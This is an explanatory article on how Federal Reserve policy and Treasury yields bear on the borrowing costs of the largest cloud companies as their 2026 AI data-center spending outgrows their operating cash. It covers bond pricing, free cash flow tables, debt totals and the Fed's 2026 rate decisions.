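# How interest rates and Federal Reserve policy came to matter for Big Tech's AI spending in 2026

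## The argument made in June 2026 and the terms it uses

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, usually taken to mean Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Until 2025 they paid for their data centers mostly with the money their businesses earned, so borrowing costs mattered little to them. In 2026 they sharply increased spending on artificial intelligence (AI) and borrowed record amounts to help pay for it, while US interest rates were rising. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, strongly influences those rates. Its decisions had long mattered to banks and homebuilders, and commentators began telling owners of technology shares to follow them too.

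The advice came thick and fast in the days after June 17, 2026, when Kevin Warsh chaired his first Fed policy meeting. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced a 12–0 vote to leave its main rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, but nine of 18 officials projected at least one increase before the end of the year, according to Market Briefs' *AI Spending Just Forced Tech Investors To Watch The Bond Market* (2026). On CNBC that week, Kate Rooney put the year's AI spending by the biggest technology companies at about $750 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge*, a column for the investing site 24/7 Wall St., took up the segment and told readers that the years of owning these companies and ignoring the Fed were over. Without the share tips, the argument goes like this:

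1. The biggest technology companies will put about $750 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, over 80 percent more than in 2025.
2. The cash their businesses bring in no longer covers that.
3. They borrow the difference.
4. Lenders set the interest on that borrowing by adding a margin to the yield on US government bonds.
5. Government bond yields, and the Fed decisions that influence them, therefore affect the return on the spending.

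### Spending and the cash behind it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. Companies publish their capex plans and report actual spending every quarter, so anyone can check the $750 billion against their accounts. Forecasts differ partly in which companies they count. Market Briefs gives $750 billion, and growth of more than 80 percent, for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) gave the same total in February for five companies, including Oracle, with growth of 67 percent. Other forecasts range from a little over $690 billion for the five, which *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) took from market data in mid-May, to about $920 billion, which Market Briefs attributes to Goldman Sachs. The choice of figure makes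 little difference to the argument, since even the lowest takes up nearly all the cash the companies generate.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings, so cash flow statements can be used to test the claim that cash no longer covers the spending. *AI Bond Market Boom Rattles Tech Investors* (Liyanage, 2026) cites UBS figures showing that hyperscaler capex may consume nearly all of 2026's operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average near 40 percent. Eufinger and Sakasai reach the same result for the group, though they expect Oracle's capex to be about twice its operating cash flow and Microsoft to keep a comfortable margin. By these estimates, the group's operating cash flow still barely covered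 its capex. But the same cash also has to pay for dividends, share buybacks and debts that fall due, so a company that wants to keep up those payments will start borrowing well before capex reaches 100 percent of operating cash flow.

That old average of 40 percent largely explains why technology investors had ignored the Fed. About sixty cents of every dollar the business brought in remained after capex. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that the five companies had historically carried much less debt than other US firms. This changed little in the early years of the AI boom. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls judged that a significant portion of the initial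 data center investment came from retained earnings, meaning profits the companies had kept. Goldman Sachs had similarly observed in October 2025 that most capex over the previous three years came out of cash the companies already held (reported in Fortune, 2025).

Alphabet, for example, had $126.8 billion of cash and $46.5 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025, after its debt had more than quadrupled in a year, according to Fortune (2026). If short-term rates rise by one percentage point, that much cash can earn roughly $1.3 billion more a year. Alphabet would pay $465 million more a year on its debt only if it had to refinance all of it at the higher rate. Considering interest alone, a Fed increase would leave such a company better off.

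Liyanage quotes Peter Boockvar of One Point BFG Wealth Partners as saying, "Tech investors are not as used to looking at rates." Market Briefs also credits Boockvar with saying that these investors are finding out what it is like to own capital-intensive, old-economy industrial businesses. Ehsan attributes an almost identical sentence to Rooney, who was probably quoting Boockvar.

### How much of the money is borrowed

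On the whole, records of bond sales and loans confirm the claim that the companies borrow the difference. The five sold $20 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, according to Eufinger and Sakasai, with about $90 billion of the 2025 total sold in the last four months of the year. They sold about $152 billion more in the first four and a half months of 2026. By October the big technology companies had borrowed around $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

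Ehsan went further and wrote that most of the $750 billion now comes from the bond market. The column's headline links the full $750 billion to debt, although that figure is total spending. Eufinger and Sakasai expected about $300 billion of bond sales in 2026 and capex of more than $690 billion. Bonds would then fund at most 43 percent of capex, and less if the companies used some of the money to repay older debts.

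Companies can also raise money by selling new shares, which carry no interest. Alphabet had announced an $80 billion share sale by early June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). By July 22, the five companies had raised nearly $302 billion from shares and bonds together, according to S&P data cited in Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), so the forecast of $300 billion from bonds alone over the full year may well have been low.

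The other complication is that some borrowing never appears in the companies' own bond totals. In a common arrangement, a separate company builds the data center and takes on the debt, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease whose payments cover the interest. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing". Eufinger and Sakasai counted roughly $65 billion of it. Adding that sum to both borrowing and spending still leaves debt at just under half of spending. On the figures available in June, debt was paying for a large and growing minority of the build-out, which is enough to support the rest of the argument.

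### One small bond

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Its face value is the amount the borrower repays at the end, and its coupon is the interest the borrower pays each year. A ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 5 percent coupon pays $50 a year. An investor who buys it for $1,000 and holds it for all ten years earns 5 percent a year. That annual return, calculated from the current price, is the bond's yield.

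If rates then rise and similar new bonds pay 6 percent, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old bond, because the same money buys $60 a year elsewhere instead of $50. The old bond's price falls to about $926. At that price a new buyer also earns 6 percent a year, partly from the $50 payments and partly from receiving $1,000 at the end, which is more than they paid. A thirty-year bond with the same coupon would fall further, to about $862, because its buyer would receive the low payments for longer. The bond's owner bears the loss, while the borrower keeps paying $50 a year and pays the 6 percent rate only when it sells its next bond.

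The yield on a company's bond is the Treasury yield plus a credit spread. The Treasury yield is the return on a US government bond of the same length. The credit spread is the extra yield that investors want for lending to a company, and they quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If ten-year Treasuries yield 4.2 percent, the 5 percent yield on the small bond consists of that 4.2 percent and a spread of 80 basis points.

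Eufinger and Sakasai report, for example, that Meta sold a thirty-year bond in October 2025 at 98 basis points over Treasuries. Ehsan gave the thirty-year Treasury yield as 4.90 percent in June 2026. A bond sold at the same spread would then have yielded 5.88 percent, about five sixths of it from the Treasury yield. This fits the market Goldman Sachs (2026) described in a video recorded on the day of Warsh's first decision, in which corporate bonds had a total yield of almost 6 percent and buyers were interested in that yield and hardly worried about the companies' health.

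The claim that lenders price this debt off Treasury yields is close to true by definition, because the spread is the debt's yield minus the Treasury yield. But it rests on an unstated assumption that evidence could refute, which is that spreads stay the same when Treasury yields rise. If higher Treasury yields attracted so many buyers that they accepted narrower spreads, borrowers' costs would rise by less than Treasury yields. Prices from new bond sales and from trading show whether this is happening. It was not happening for the longest bonds in late May. Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, written for the bond manager PIMCO, found that spreads on hyperscalers' long-dated bonds had widened, largely because the companies had sold so many of them. Axios distinguished between the two parts of the yield in July: worries about the companies' finances were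 raising their borrowing costs, but those costs would have gone up anyway because Treasury yields had risen.

The Fed's part in this is indirect. It sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, but it does not set the yield on ten-year or thirty-year bonds. The top of the range had stood at 3.75 percent since December 2025, yet the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about half a percentage point between late February and late May. Karoui traced most of that rise to changing expectations about what the Fed would do later. Advisor Perspectives' *Fed's Interest Rate Decision* (2026) reports that by October 28 the range was 3.75 to 4 percent, after the first increase since 2023. Showing that a particular Fed decision raised Meta's or Oracle's costs therefore requires showing that it moved long-term yields, and by more than investors had already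 allowed for.

### Three ways for rates to matter

The last step, that yields and the Fed affect the return on the spending, is harder to test than the others. In the June commentary, it combines three effects that work at different speeds and require different evidence.

The most obvious effect of higher rates is a larger interest bill. One extra basis point on $1 billion of debt costs $100,000 a year. The increase applies only to new borrowing and to loans with a floating rate, one that moves with the market. According to BNN Bloomberg, hyperscalers prefer long fixed rates because buildings, land and power connections can last 20 to 30 years, though AI chips may need replacing every few years. Private lenders usually want a floating rate, but a borrower can fix its payments with a swap, a contract that exchanges floating payments for fixed ones. Higher rates should therefore raise interest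 bills gradually, as companies sell new bonds. Comparing interest expense with profits in the companies' accounts would show how large the effect is.

Rates also change the return that a new project must earn. Farran (2026), in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too*, argued that a Fed more inclined to raise rates could lift these companies' cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders together require, and so the return required of AI investments. Many companies express this requirement as a hurdle rate, a minimum return below which they reject a project. If $1,000 of equipment brings back $1,080 after a year, a company with a hurdle rate of 7 percent buys it and a company with a hurdle rate of 9 percent does not. This applies even to companies that don't borrow, because the cash they spend on servers could have earned about 4.5 percent in ten-year Treasuries in June,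 with almost no risk. Companies canceling or delaying data centers because yields had risen would confirm the effect, but it could easily fail to appear. If managers expect to earn 20 percent, or fear falling behind a rival more than they fear a mediocre return, an extra point on the hurdle rate changes no decisions.

The remaining effect is on the value of the companies' shares, and it depends little on how much the companies owe. A share is a claim on future profits, which investors discount by working out what sum today would grow into them at the return they require. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 of profit ten years away is worth $614 now. At 6 percent it is worth $558, or 9 percent less. Ehsan wrote that the ten-year Treasury yield "now" sets the discount rate on distant AI profits, but it affected that rate just as much when Alphabet had almost no debt. Boockvar's remark is about what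 investors usually watched, and it does not show that interest rates didn't affect the shares before.

Share prices around Fed announcements are the natural evidence for this effect, but those of June 17 are not very informative. Liyanage reports that after the announcement the S&P 500, an index of large US companies across industries, fell 1.2 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 1.3 percent. Such a small gap gives little sign that technology shares were especially exposed, although the comparison is limited because the same big technology companies also make up a large share of the S&P 500.

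These effects are easy to confuse. A company that has fixed the rate on all its debt can see its shares fall on a day when its interest bill does not change. PGIM's *Tech Volatility Returns as Rate Outlook Shifts* (2026), a note from an asset manager, discussed a week of swings in technology shares alongside the prospect of higher borrowing costs for companies building AI, as if the interest bill explained the share prices, which it might in part.

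Lenders can also refuse a borrower or cap what they will lend, whatever the Fed does. By late November, this point had become a separate version of the June claim. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), head of North America investment grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, proposed that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution. Investment grade means a credit rating of BBB-/Baa3 or better, which many insurers and pension funds require before they will buy a bond. If those buyers decide they already hold enough hyperscaler debt, spreads can widen and bond sales can shrink even while Treasury yields are falling.

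## How AI spending outgrew the companies' own cash

In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had about $128 billion left after paying for capital expenditure. By the autumn of 2026 all three were spending more than their businesses brought in, Amazon over the twelve months to September and the other two in the July–September quarter. Oracle had been doing so for longer. Of the five, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

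The table shows the five companies' latest results. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June and Oracle's from June to May, so the table compares single quarters for those two.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Capex in 2026 | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $91bn | $195–205bn planned | about $180bn, year to September 2026 | $19.7bn, year to September 2026; −$9.1bn, July–September |
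| Amazon | $128bn | $220bn planned | $168.3bn, year to September 2026 | −$42.4bn, year to September 2026 |
| Meta | $72.2bn | $135–145bn planned | about $32.8bn, July–September 2026 | −$2.1bn, July–September 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $35bn, July–September | $45.2bn, July–September; about $170bn for the year | more than its cash spending on property and equipment | positive |
| Oracle | $8.5bn, June–August | $28.5bn, June–August; $90–95bn planned for the year to May 2027 | about $23.1bn, June–August 2026 | −$5.4bn, June–August 2026; −$23.7bn, year to May 2026 |

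### Why the five companies differ

Amazon spends the most and had little spare cash to begin with. Its business generated $139.5 billion in 2025, of which only $11.2 billion remained after capex, according to its results for the year. Measured over the preceding twelve months, that remainder fell to $1.2 billion in March and minus $7.6 billion in June, according to the first- and second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), and to minus $42.4 billion by September. The business itself was doing well, with operating cash flow up by $37.6 billion on a year earlier, but purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion, according to the third-quarter release (Amazon, 2026). The $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026 also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so some of it has little to do with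 AI.

Alphabet started with much more free cash flow, about $73 billion in 2025, but used it up by doubling its capex. It spent $51.4 billion in July–September 2026, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier and equal to 121 percent of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In July, Alphabet had raised its full-year capex plan by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Its free cash flow was about negative $4.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026, and was positive for the year to September only because of a strong final quarter in 2025.

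Capex explains only part of Alphabet's bad third quarter. Operating income rose 30 percent, but operating cash flow fell 13 percent. One reason is that Alphabet has started selling complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. It put $11 billion into inventory in nine months, probably in large part for that business. Equipment held for sale counts as inventory, not capex, so spending on it reduces operating cash flow.

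Meta had $43.6 billion left after capital spending in 2025, out of the $115.8 billion its business generated, according to its annual results. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $784 million left (Meta, 2026). In the third, it spent $2.1 billion more than it generated, as capital spending rose to $34.9 billion from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Legal costs will also draw on Meta's cash. It has agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over ten years in a youth safety settlement, and it plans to appeal a $25 billion privacy penalty. In June, Eufinger and Sakasai expected both Alphabet and Meta to have a small cash surplus for 2026. After three quarters, Alphabet would need a much better fourth quarter to have one.

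Microsoft's advantage comes largely from raising its spending more slowly than its rivals. Its capex grew 30 percent in a year, to $45.2 billion, and it kept positive free cash flow when its rivals did not, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders. Microsoft's capex figure includes finance leases, which let a company use an asset now and pay for it over several years, so Microsoft has not yet paid all of the $45.2 billion. This makes its free cash flow look stronger, though by less than before, because leases now make up a smaller share of capex.

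Microsoft's full-year figure is less certain. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives about $170 billion for 2026 and more than $50 billion for the October–December quarter. Microsoft usually plans by financial year, but the number fits the calendar year better. Subtracting the September and December quarters leaves about $75 billion for the other two. That would be a natural run-up if those quarters were in early 2026, as in the calendar year, but a sharp cut if they were in early 2027, as in the financial year.

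Oracle is the smallest business of the five. Ehsan puts its free cash flow at minus $23.69 billion for the financial year that ended in May 2026. In the next three months, it spent $28.5 billion on capex and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). It had spent $8.5 billion on capex in the same quarter a year earlier, according to *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese outlet Ifeng (凤凰网科技).

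A shortfall of $5.4 billion looks small for such an increase. It implies operating cash flow of about $23.1 billion in a quarter when Oracle's revenue was only $19.3 billion. This can happen when customers pay in advance or a company delays paying its own bills, and prepayment probably accounts for a good part of the difference. On the September earnings call, Oracle's managers said that new AI contracts worth more than $30 billion required no extra capital from Oracle because customers prepay or supply their own hardware, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a summary by 龙 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Oracle plans capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year to May 2027 but expects to put in no more than $70 billion of its own cash, net.

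### Where "more than 80 percent" comes from

The 80 percent figure comes from Market Briefs and excludes Oracle. If $750 billion is more than 80 percent above the 2025 level, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta must have spent less than $417 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $292 billion. That leaves up to $125 billion for Microsoft, or about $31 billion a quarter. This is plausible because Microsoft spent about $35 billion in July–September 2025 and its spending was rising.

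Chalfin and Pugh's lower growth figure of 67 percent also counts Oracle. It implies 2025 spending of about $449 billion, at least $32 billion more than the four-company figure. Oracle was then spending $8.5 billion a quarter, or $34 billion a year, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

By October the estimates were higher. Gerut reported that Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected technology infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, an increase of 96 percent. Otto's total may cover a slightly different set of companies. The four companies' own plans, taken at the middle of each range, add up to about $730 billion, so the June total still looks about right. Growth varies widely by company. Alphabet's plan implies growth of nearly 120 percent and Amazon's about 72 percent, while Microsoft's growth would be only about 36 percent if it spent the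 full $125 billion in 2025.

### What fills the gap

Bonds are the largest source of outside money. Writing at the end of November, Brill listed what each company had borrowed in 2026:

| Issuer | In dollars | In other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63bn | about $36bn | about $99bn |
| Alphabet | $45bn | about $35bn | about $80bn |
| Meta | $25bn | none listed | $25bn |
| Oracle | $25bn | none listed | $25bn |
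| Microsoft | none | none | none |
| All five | $158bn | about $71bn | about $229bn |

New shares come next, and Alphabet accounts for most of them. It had announced an $80 billion share sale by June, and in the third quarter it raised $12.4 billion from that sale and $28.7 billion from new bonds. Meta said in October that it would create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. Bank loans are harder to add up, partly because a company can arrange a loan long before it draws any money. Ehsan quotes Kate Rooney of CNBC, who said in June that Amazon had filed the paperwork for a loan facility.

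Some of the money is borrowed by special purpose vehicles, separate companies that build data centers and lease them to the hyperscalers. The largest item in Eufinger and Sakasai's $65 billion total is a $27 billion joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl that is paying for Meta's Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana. The total also includes loans for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Some of this borrowing dates from 2025, so the deals they counted come to less than $65 billion for 2026, though vehicles set up since June would add to that amount.

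Leasing and renting spread the cost over time. Alphabet told investors in July that it was renting computing capacity from other cloud companies because it could not build its own fast enough. Rent is an operating cost, so renting reduces Alphabet's operating cash flow and leaves its capex unchanged. Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments to future payments, running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet may meet many of these commitments from future income, but they limit how quickly it could cut its spending.

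The last source is money that shareholders used to receive. Companies often return spare cash by buying back their own shares, and they can stop at any time. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, all of it before October, and its only payment to shareholders in the second quarter of 2026 was a $1.35 billion dividend. A full year without buybacks would save Meta slightly more than it raised from bonds in 2026. Alphabet also bought no shares in the third quarter. Microsoft still paid shareholders $10.2 billion that quarter through dividends and buybacks, according to its results release, *FY27 Q1*.

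### Does the bond market pay for most of it?

Brill's $229 billion in bonds is 31 percent of the $750 billion in capex, much less than the "most" in Ehsan's column. The share is also well below the 43 percent upper limit from the June forecasts. Adding all $65 billion of off-balance-sheet borrowing to both the debt and the capex raises the share to 36 percent. Aberdeen Investments' *The AI boom is coming to bond markets* (2026) still quoted a lower capex forecast of about $600 billion in July, but bonds would cover only 38 percent of that.

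The cash flow statements also show that operating cash flow was large enough to cover at least four fifths of recent capex at each of the five companies. It equaled about 96 percent of Alphabet's capex over the first nine months of 2026 and about 98 percent of Meta's over the second and third quarters. The share was 80 percent at Amazon over the year to September and 81 percent at Oracle over the latest quarter, with help from Oracle's customers. Microsoft's operating cash flow exceeded its cash spending on property and equipment. No one can trace which dollars paid for the capex, so a company could equally say that it used operating cash for its dividend and bonds for construction.

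The companies also raised far more money than they needed to cover their cash shortfalls. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds and shares in a quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. This is partly because companies raise money before they need it. Meta's long-term debt rose by $24.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and its cash and securities rose by $8.7 billion. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, and it generated only $42.3 billion in the third. The companies also use some of the money to pay dividends, repay maturing debts and invest in other companies.

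Debt matters more to the growth in spending than to its level. If the four companies spent about $417 billion in 2025 and $750 billion in 2026, the increase is $333 billion, and bond sales in 2026 equal about two thirds of it. That comparison somewhat overstates the role of debt, because the companies had already sold $109 billion of bonds in 2025. Bond sales rose by about $120 billion, a little over a third of the increase in capex.

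At Amazon, growth in operating cash flow covered about 40 percent of the growth in capex over the year to September. At Alphabet, it covered roughly a fifth over nine months. Both companies met much of the remainder by using up the surplus they had been earning. Because they can't use that surplus again, outside money will have to pay for nearly all of the difference if capex keeps growing faster than operating cash flow in 2027. In December, as in June, the bond market does not pay for most AI spending, but it pays for a much larger share of additional spending than of the total.

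### Why the debt totals disagree

Published totals for AI borrowing range from about $150 billion to about $500 billion, mostly because they count different things. The most basic difference is the period covered. Ehsan's summary lists $55 billion of bonds for Alphabet, which combines $31.1 billion from early 2026 with $24.8 billion from November 2025. The Straits Times figure of about $500 billion covers borrowing since 2024.

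Brill's list for 2026 includes $158 billion of dollar bonds and $71 billion of bonds in other currencies, nearly a third of the total. Counting only dollar bonds would leave out almost half of Alphabet's borrowing but none of Oracle's, which would distort comparisons between companies.

Some totals include other borrowers' debt or money that isn't debt. Aberdeen Investments cites $121 billion of hyperscaler bonds for 2025 and about $180 billion of debt related to data centers, which includes other borrowers. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) gave $255 billion for the five companies in early June, counting new shares as well as bonds. Treating that total as borrowing would wrongly suggest that the companies had borrowed more by June than Brill found by the end of November.

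Bond sales also differ from debt owed, because companies use some new bonds to repay old ones. Brill reports that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. Adding Eufinger and Sakasai's $109 billion for 2025 to Brill's $229 billion for 2026 gives $338 billion of bonds sold, which is fairly close. Loans or other debts probably make up the difference.

On Brill's numbers, the forecast of $300 billion of bond sales in 2026 now looks too high, because the companies would have to sell another $71 billion in December to reach it. S&P's higher count, nearly $302 billion by late July, included new shares, and Alphabet's share sale could account for much of the gap.

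### How long the shortfall could last

Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If so, their need to borrow could begin to fall in 2028. The forecast depends on capex growing more slowly after 2027 while operating cash flow keeps rising. Brill also cites a projection that the companies' EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of assets) will grow 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

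A rough calculation shows how much depends on that growth rate. Suppose operating cash flow in 2026 equals Otto's capex estimate of $790 billion and then grows 30 percent a year, in line with EBITDA. In 2027 it would reach about $1,030 billion, about $170 billion less than the $1.2 trillion of capex Otto expects that year. That shortfall is close to Brill's figure. By 2029 operating cash flow would be about $1,740 billion, and free cash flow would be positive if capex grew by less than about 20 percent a year after 2027.

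If operating cash flow grows 20 percent a year instead, the 2027 shortfall is about $250 billion. Operating cash flow then reaches only $1,370 billion in 2029, and capex would have to grow by less than 7 percent a year for the companies to break even. That would be a drastic slowdown after a year in which capex nearly doubled.

EBITDA is also an imperfect guide to cash because it doesn't subtract interest, tax, or money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. In Alphabet's third quarter, operating income rose 30 percent while operating cash flow fell 13 percent. One quarter is weak evidence, and the cash may come back when Alphabet sells the inventory. But if profits turned into cash that slowly across the group, the shortfall would be larger and last longer than Brill expects.

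Brill has a professional interest in how investors see these companies' debt. Invesco manages portfolios that may hold their bonds, which are worth more if other investors believe the shortfall is temporary. But Brill also writes that Invesco is keeping money in reserve to buy more of the debt as it gets cheaper, so the firm also has reason to welcome some doubt about it. The forecast that the companies will need another two years of heavy borrowing fits both interests.

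## How a Federal Reserve decision reaches the rate a technology company pays

A company that needs outside money for several more years cares about the rate investors require each time it sells bonds. The Fed directly controls only one part of that rate, what banks charge each other for overnight loans, and no hyperscaler borrows at the overnight rate. The rest depends on what investors expect the Fed to do later and how much extra return they want for taking risks.

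### From the overnight rate to the coupon

The Fed keeps the federal funds rate inside its target range mainly by paying banks interest on the money they hold there. In July 2026, it paid 3.65 percent and the range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent, according to the notes issued with that month's decision (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank that can earn 3.65 percent at the Fed has little reason to lend to another bank for much less.

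Someone with money to lend for ten years can lend it overnight again and again at each night's rate, or buy a ten-year Treasury bond and fix the return now. If the bond yielded far less than the overnight rates investors expected over the decade, few would buy it, and its price would fall until the yield became competitive. The ten-year yield therefore tends to stay near the average overnight rate investors expect over the next ten years.

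The ten-year Treasury yield rarely equals the average overnight rate that investors expect over the ten years, because buying the bond and lending overnight repeatedly carry different risks. If inflation picks up and the Fed raises rates further than investors expected, the overnight lender soon earns more, while the bondholder keeps the old yield. Investors usually want extra yield, called the term premium, for accepting that risk. The Treasury yield is therefore the expected average plus the term premium, and a company pays its credit spread on top.

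The company sets the coupon at the total, or slightly below it, on the day of the sale. Later Fed decisions don't change the coupon, but they affect the rate on a floating-rate loan within weeks or months.

Nobody can observe the term premium directly, because nobody knows what overnight rate investors expect in, say, 2034. The ten-year yield was 5.07 percent on December 3, 2026, according to Yicai. If investors expect the Fed to raise its rate once in December and then leave it near 4.125 percent for a decade, the term premium is about 0.95 percentage points. If they expect two more increases in 2027 and no cuts after that, the average expected rate is about 4.6 percent and the term premium is about half a point. *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (Brooks, 2026) gives grounds for both assumptions. The median projection by Fed officials in September had no increases in 2027, while market prices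 in early December implied two.

### Why an expected increase changes little

On the morning of October 28, traders put the odds of a December increase at 86 percent (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). At those odds, the expected overnight rate already includes 0.215 percentage points of a quarter-point increase, and announcing the increase would add the remaining 0.035. If investors expect the higher rate to last two years out of ten, the announcement raises the average expected rate over the decade by 0.7 basis points. A complete surprise would add 5 basis points on the same assumption, or 25 if investors expected the increase to last all ten years. These figures exclude any change in the term premium, which could easily be larger.

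News about the Fed's later decisions can affect borrowing costs more than the decision itself. The Fed left its rate alone on June 17, as economists had widely expected, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady amid resurgent inflation*, so the news that day was officials' projections of an increase. *2-Year Jumps to 16-Month High* (Torres, 2026), written for the broker Interactive Brokers, reported that the two-year Treasury yield reached its highest level in 16 months five days later. Torres attributed part of that day's rise in yields to SpaceX's first bond sale, but also cited Warsh's commitment to bringing inflation down to 2 percent.

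The reverse happened in late November. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, found the ten-year yield falling while the Fed prepared to raise its rate. Investors had factored in the increase weeks earlier and were reacting to other news.

### What the Fed, the Treasury and yields did in 2026

The Fed lowered its target range to 3.5 to 3.75 percent in December 2025 and left it there for nine months, but Treasury yields still rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), the conflict in the Middle East drove much of the market's movement in the spring, and two- and ten-year yields edged up further before the April meeting. Near-term inflation compensation, the extra yield on ordinary Treasuries over Treasuries whose payments rise with consumer prices, also edged up further.

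| Date in 2026 | Fed target range | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | 10-year minus 2-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 3.50–3.75% | about 4.20% | 4.49% | 4.90% | 0.29 points |
| October 15 | 3.75–4.00% | 4.77% | 5.10% | 5.43% | 0.33 points |
| Early November | 3.75–4.00% | 4.46% | 4.84% | – | 0.38 points |
| December 3 | 3.75–4.00% | 4.86% | 5.07% | 5.42% | 0.21 points |

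The June figures come from Ehsan, and the October figures are from Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026). The November levels are from 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026).

On July 29 the Fed held its rate again, this time by 9 votes to 3. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan wanted an immediate quarter-point increase. Treasury yields had risen 25 to 30 basis points since the June meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes. Traders had fully priced in one rate increase by September and another by the end of March 2027.

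Long-term yields kept rising after that meeting. In the weeks before the central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made what Brooks calls an "unusual buyback announcement". In a buyback, the Treasury buys some of its outstanding bonds before they fall due. If it buys long bonds and pays for them by selling short-term bills, investors have fewer long bonds to hold, which should push long-term yields down. The announcement didn't clearly lower them, and the Federal Reserve's September minutes cite market commentary that uncertainty about the buybacks had helped to raise term premiums.

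Warsh then took a tougher line on inflation in the Jackson Hole speech. Brooks argues that the rise in long-term yields left Warsh no other choice. Promising higher short-term rates can hold down long-term rates if investors come to believe that the Fed will control inflation, because they then demand less extra yield to protect against it. There was no quick sign that this worked. Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries rose by about 35 basis points between the July and September meetings, though they might have risen further without the speech.

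By the September meeting, Fed staff estimated that consumer prices had risen 3.8 percent over the year to August, nearly twice the Fed's goal. On September 16 the Fed raised its target range to 3.75 to 4 percent. The ten-year yield had just reached 5 percent, Roytburg (2026) noted in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. It rose to 5.19 percent by October 14 and fell to 5.10 percent the next day. From June 22 to October 15, the Fed's rate rose by 0.25 percentage points, the thirty-year yield by 0.53 and the ten-year yield by 0.61. The change in the Fed's rate would therefore have understated the increase in hyperscalers' new borrowing costs by more than half.

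The Fed held its rate again on October 28 by a vote of 10 to 2, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Hammack and Lisa Cook wanted another increase. Warsh told reporters that financial conditions had tightened since September but declined to call them tight, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). About a week later the ten-year yield had fallen to 4.84 percent, and by early December it was back above 5 percent, though the Fed's rate hadn't changed.

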